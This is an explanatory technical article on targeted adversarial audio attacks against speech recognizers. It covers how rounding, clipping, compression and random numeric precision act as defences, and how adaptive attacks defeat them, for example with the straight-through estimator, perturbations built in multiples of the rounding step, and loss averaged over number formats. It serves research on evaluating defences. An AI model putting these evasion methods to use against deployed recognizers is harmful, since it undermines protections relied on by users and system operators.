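The optimizer produces fractional numbers, but a 16-bit file stores only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Saving a finished attack therefore changes it slightly, and even this small change can stop the recognizer from producing the target transcript. An attacker can prevent this by making the perturbation robust to small errors, but that requires more noise. Some defences exploit this sensitivity by rounding the audio more coarsely or changing the precision of the recognizer's arithmetic.

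### How much rounding changes

Rounding moves each sample by at most half a unit. The original samples are already whole numbers, so only the perturbation changes:

round(x + δ) = x + round(δ)

Rounding distorts the perturbation more in quieter recordings. At −45 dB, the level at which Carlini and Wagner could silence any phrase, the perturbation peaks at about 184 units if the recording's loudest sample reaches the limit of the 16-bit range. The largest rounding error, half a unit, is 0.3% of that peak. If the recording peaks at 1,000 units, the perturbation peaks at about 6, and half a unit is 9% of its peak. Rounding then returns about one sample in eleven to its original value, assuming the perturbation takes all values up to its peak equally often.

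Rounding also sets a minimum distortion. The quietest perturbation a 16-bit file can hold has a peak of one unit, which is −90 dB relative to a full-scale recording and −60 dB relative to one that peaks at 1,000 units. Most published attacks stay well above this minimum. An attack by Cheng and colleagues that keeps speech language models talking comes close, with a cap of about 3 units.

Carlini and Wagner's released code, which is newer than the code behind their paper, rounds the samples only when it writes the file. An attack can therefore succeed during optimization and fail once saved. The code's instructions end with a separate step that runs the recognizer on the saved file.

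### Why half a unit can undo an attack

The attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works by lowering its loudness cap after each success, so it ends close to the point where DeepSpeech no longer outputs the target transcript. A small change to the recording in the wrong direction then changes the transcript, and losing the target symbol in a single frame can be enough.

Rounding errors are a weak push, however, because they have no consistent direction. As in a single-step attack, deliberately moving every sample by half a unit in the most harmful direction would change the loss by about 0.5 · Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient at sample i. Rounding errors are roughly random and mostly cancel, so their typical effect is only

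0.29 · √(Σ gᵢ²)

where 0.29 is the root-mean-square rounding error. In a three-second clip of 48,000 samples with gradients of similar size, the deliberate change is about 380 times as effective. Rounding should therefore break an attack only if the margin is extremely thin or the perturbation depends on the exact sample values.

In the slides for their 2018 talk, Carlini and Wagner say they had to add Gaussian noise during optimization for their adversarial examples to survive rounding to 16 bits, and they describe this as a way to prevent overfitting. The noise shifts the samples slightly, so a perturbation that works only for one exact set of values keeps producing a high loss, and the optimizer has to find one that also works for nearby values. The slides don't give the amount of noise or the share of attacks that failed without it.

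### Random noise of ten units

Liu and colleagues, whose own attack on DeepSpeech changes only a fraction of the samples, also tested how well the 2018 examples withstand noise. They added a random number between −θ and θ to each sample and checked whether the transcript stayed the same. They write in their introduction that the examples "become invalid" at ±10 units, but later report that most stopped producing the target transcript above ±10 and all had by ±25.

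This result shows that the attack has little margin for added noise, but not that rounding alone breaks it, because noise of ±10 units is 20 times as large as rounding error. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, that noise is at −60 dB, and a perturbation at −31 dB has a peak 28 times as high.

Some of the failures may come from DeepSpeech itself. Liu and colleagues describe noise of ±10 as too small to change the transcript of ordinary speech, but in their results no more than about 70% of unaltered recordings had unchanged transcripts at any noise level. So an attacked recording whose transcript changes under this noise isn't necessarily more fragile than ordinary speech.

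Liu and colleagues' own examples were about as stable as the unaltered recordings, and more stable when the noise was below ±10. Liu and colleagues suggest that small noise cancels part of the perturbation and brings the audio closer to the original. But that change should make the target transcription less likely to survive, so it can't explain the stability. Their targets were short commands, which may have left more margin, and they don't say whether they tested the 2018 attack with the same targets.

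### What a safety margin costs

Carlini and Wagner also built examples to survive random noise at −30 dB, which increased the distortion by about 10 dB. From their mean of −31 dB, that gives −21 dB, or about three times the amplitude. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, the noise would reach about 316 units, slightly more than the 282 of an ordinary perturbation. Rounding error in the same recording is at most −86 dB, so protecting against rounding alone should add far less than 10 dB of distortion. Nobody seems to have published the actual increase.

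Attacks needed about 15 dB more distortion, or 5.6 times the amplitude, to survive MP3 compression. MP3 encoding has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner used the straight-through estimator. At each step, they compressed the audio, computed the gradient for the compressed version, and applied it to the uncompressed audio as if compression had changed nothing. Single steps are often wrong, but the errors average out over many steps.

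The same method works for rounding, whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same. The MP3 option in the released code covers both rounding and compression, since it rounds the audio to 16 bits before compressing it.

The 10 and 15 dB figures are approximate, and the paper gives neither the number of recordings nor the MP3 settings. The settings may matter a lot. In tests on systems that identify speakers, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) found that the attack needed close to 15 dB more distortion to survive MP3 compression at a constant bit rate. At a variable bit rate, it succeeded with no obvious increase in distortion.

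Compression works much better against an attacker who doesn't expect it. *ADAGIO* (2018) reports that compressing audio with MP3 or AMR, a format for phone calls, largely removed adversarial perturbations. It excluded attackers who adapt to the compression, on the grounds that their attacks were too slow and often failed to converge, though Carlini and Wagner had made such attacks work for MP3 that same year.

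Recent results on compression as a defence are mixed, even against attacks that only aim to cause errors. In one comparison in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), MP3 compression lowered Whisper's word error rate under attack from 38.5% to 19.6% but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 10.1% to 17.5%. Roh and colleagues, who designed their attack around a codec, conclude that lossy compression is better seen as an opening for attackers than as a defence.

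### Two kinds of clipping

An attack clips values in two places. It clips the altered recording, x + δ, to fit the 16-bit range of the file format, and it clips the perturbation δ to keep it quiet, using a cap the attacker can adjust. In the released code, this cap starts at 2,000 units regardless of the recording's loudness. That is 24 dB below the peak of a full-scale recording but twice the peak of one that only reaches 1,000 units.

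The 16-bit format's limit on sample values matters only for loud recordings. This table shows how it affects a 300-unit change that is within the attacker's cap.

| Original sample | Intended change | Stored sample | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +300 | 10,300 | +300 |
| 32,600 | +300 | 32,767 | +167 |
| 32,767 | +300 | 32,767 | 0 |
| 32,767 | −300 | 32,467 | −300 |

A sample at full scale can only move toward zero. If the perturbation is capped at −31 dB in a full-scale recording, or about 924 units, clipping affects only samples within 924 units of either end of the range. Ordinary speech has few of these, but a recording made with the microphone turned up too high can have long runs of them.

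Clipping only when saving the file can remove changes that the transcript depends on. If clipping is part of the optimization, the optimizer can make up for the lost changes elsewhere. However, the gradient is then zero for any sample past the limit, because moving the sample slightly doesn't change its clipped value.

An attacker can avoid clipping by turning the recording down before adding the perturbation. For a perturbation at −31 dB, a reduction of about a quarter of a decibel is enough, and a listener is unlikely to notice it. However, the drop in volume alone would count as a distortion of about −31 dB in a sample-by-sample comparison with the original file.

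### Coarser rounding as a defence

If rounding to 16 bits can break fragile attacks, rounding to fewer bits should break more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, rounded each sample to the nearest multiple of 256, which leaves 8 bits and moves a sample by up to 128 units. For attacks on DeepSpeech that didn't account for the rounding, this cut errors in transcribing the speaker's real words to 28% of their previous level on LibriSpeech and 74% on Common Voice. It also increased errors on unaltered speech by 13% and 56% respectively.

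Yang and colleagues then attacked the defended system with perturbations built from multiples of the rounding step q. For any whole number k,

Q(x + q·k) = Q(x) + q·k

where Q is the rounding. The perturbation passes through intact, although rounding still changes the speech underneath. The attack succeeded for 98% of 50 LibriSpeech recordings and all 50 from Common Voice.

The distortion rose from −36 to −11 dB on LibriSpeech and from −36 to −9.5 dB on Common Voice, which is 18 to 20 times the amplitude, although the paper calls the added distortion small.

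*WaveGuard* shows that an attacker can defeat even coarser rounding with much less noise. Its detector transcribes a recording before and after rounding it to 6 bits, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. To evade the detector, the attack adds a second loss term so that the rounded version also produces the target transcript, and uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step.

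Rounding to 6 bits leaves steps of 1,024 units, but a smaller perturbation can survive it. If the defence rounds to the nearest multiple of 1,024, a sample of 500 becomes 0 and a sample of 520 becomes 1,024. The attacker can therefore turn a change of 20 units into one of 1,024 by pushing a sample across the midpoint. The perturbation's peak averaged 215 units in this test, enough to do this to about 42% of samples if their values are spread evenly between steps. It would rarely work in quiet passages, where samples stay near zero.

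The table compares *WaveGuard*'s results for several defences, each against an attacker who knew about it. The tests used DeepSpeech, 100 Common Voice recordings and four target phrases. The last two defences rebuild the waveform from a compact description of the speech, and the attack on them started from a looser cap.

| Defence | Average peak of δ | Relative distortion | Exact target after the defence |
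|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 units | −45.3 dB | 100% |
| Filtering out low and high frequencies | 92 units | −44.1 dB | 72% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 units | −36.7 dB | 81% |
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 342 units | −32.7 dB | 78% |
| Rebuilding from a model of the vocal tract | 2,167 units | −16.7 dB | 73% |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 2,461 units | −15.1 dB | 31% |

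The attacker lost 8.6 dB to rounding, but the attack then defeated the detector. The probability that the detector rated an attacked recording as more suspicious than an ordinary one fell from 0.99 to 0.11. This is below 0.5 because rounding now changed the transcripts of attacked recordings less than those of ordinary speech, so the attacked recordings looked safer.

*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) adds perturbations to audio puzzles so that people can solve them but speech recognizers can't. Someone using a recognizer to solve the puzzles can round the audio samples to try to remove the perturbations. With rounding to multiples of 1,024, the recognizer Jasper solved more than 16% of the puzzles. This fell to 6% when the designers included the rounding in their optimization.

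Coarse rounding remains a standard test, and *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) includes it among its defences. But even attacks that weren't designed to withstand rounding sometimes work. *PhantomSound* (2023) found, contrary to earlier work, that rounding failed to stop an attack made without access to the model's parameters. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), rounding to 8 bits clearly weakened the attacks but didn't fully restore the original meaning.

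### Changing the recognizer's own precision

A recognizer also rounds numbers inside its network. Computers commonly use 32-bit numbers (FP32), which keep about seven significant digits, or one of two faster 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. FP16 keeps about three digits, while BF16 keeps two to three but covers a much wider range. Switching formats slightly changes every intermediate result. This rarely matters for ordinary speech, but it can stop a perturbation tuned to one format from working.

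Pizarro and colleagues turned this into a defence that picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. They tested a CTC model based on wav2vec 2.0, a recurrent encoder-decoder, a Transformer and Whisper, and trained each separately in all three formats. They then computed 100 attacks per model at the precision it was trained in. The table shows their results for the English models trained in FP32.

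| Model | Exact target, FP32 | Exact target, FP16 | Exact target, BF16 | Exact target, random format | Ordinary word error, FP32 → random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61% | 2.04% → 2.04% |
| Recurrent | 100% | 52% | 23% | 59% | 2.80% → 3.03% |
| Transformer | 100% | 65% | 43% | 69% | 2.15% → 2.15% |
| Whisper | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% | 2.03% → 2.03% |

Only 28% of the attacks computed on Whisper in FP32 worked when the same model ran in FP16. An attacker who knows a model's parameters but not its number format may therefore fail.

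The random choice can't stop more than about two-thirds of these attacks, because it has a one-in-three chance of picking the format the attacker used. It stopped 28% to 66% of them across all twelve English models. If the attacker can try the same file repeatedly and the system draws a new format each time, the chance of at least one match is 87% after five attempts.

A failed attack also doesn't mean that the recognizer recovered the speaker's words, since Pizarro and colleagues compared the transcripts only with the target. For the CTC model in the table, transcripts that missed the target got roughly 28% of the target's words wrong on average, so they still contained much of the attacker's text. With Whisper, little of the target text remained.

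Ordinary accuracy barely changed for most models. The exception was the recurrent model trained in FP16, whose word error rate on clean speech rose from 2.92% to 5.75% in BF16 and averaged 3.84% with random formats.

Louder perturbations survived the change of format better, which would be expected if they lie further from the edge of the target region. Pizarro and colleagues also tested attacks that hide their noise by masking. On five of the twelve English models, these masked attacks were louder than the ordinary attacks, as measured by segmental SNR, and random precision stopped 12% to 25% of them, compared with 31% to 55% of the ordinary ones. On the other seven models, the masked attacks were quieter, and random precision stopped them more often than the ordinary ones on four models and about equally often on three.

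The defence can also run a recording in all three formats and flag it if the transcripts disagree. This worked well for the CTC and recurrent models, where an attacked recording looked more suspicious than an ordinary one 91% to 98% of the time. For the Transformer and Whisper, the figure was 75% to 86%.

An attacker who expects the defence can defeat it by averaging the loss over all three formats. Every such attack produced the exact target, and detection on the German CTC models was no better than chance. Segmental SNR on those models was 17.4 to 18.8 dB, only 1 to 2.4 dB lower than for ordinary attacks.

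*EMPIR* (2020), a similar defence for image classifiers, had already failed this way. It took a majority vote among networks of different numerical precision. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) averaged the networks' outputs, ran 100 gradient steps against the average, and cut the system's accuracy to 1.5%.

Pizarro and colleagues strengthened the defence by also measuring how uncertain the model was about each token in all three formats. To evade this version, the attacker had to lower the segmental SNR to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, which makes the noise about as strong as the speech. The detector still did no better than chance against these attacks, so the protection depends on a person hearing the noise.
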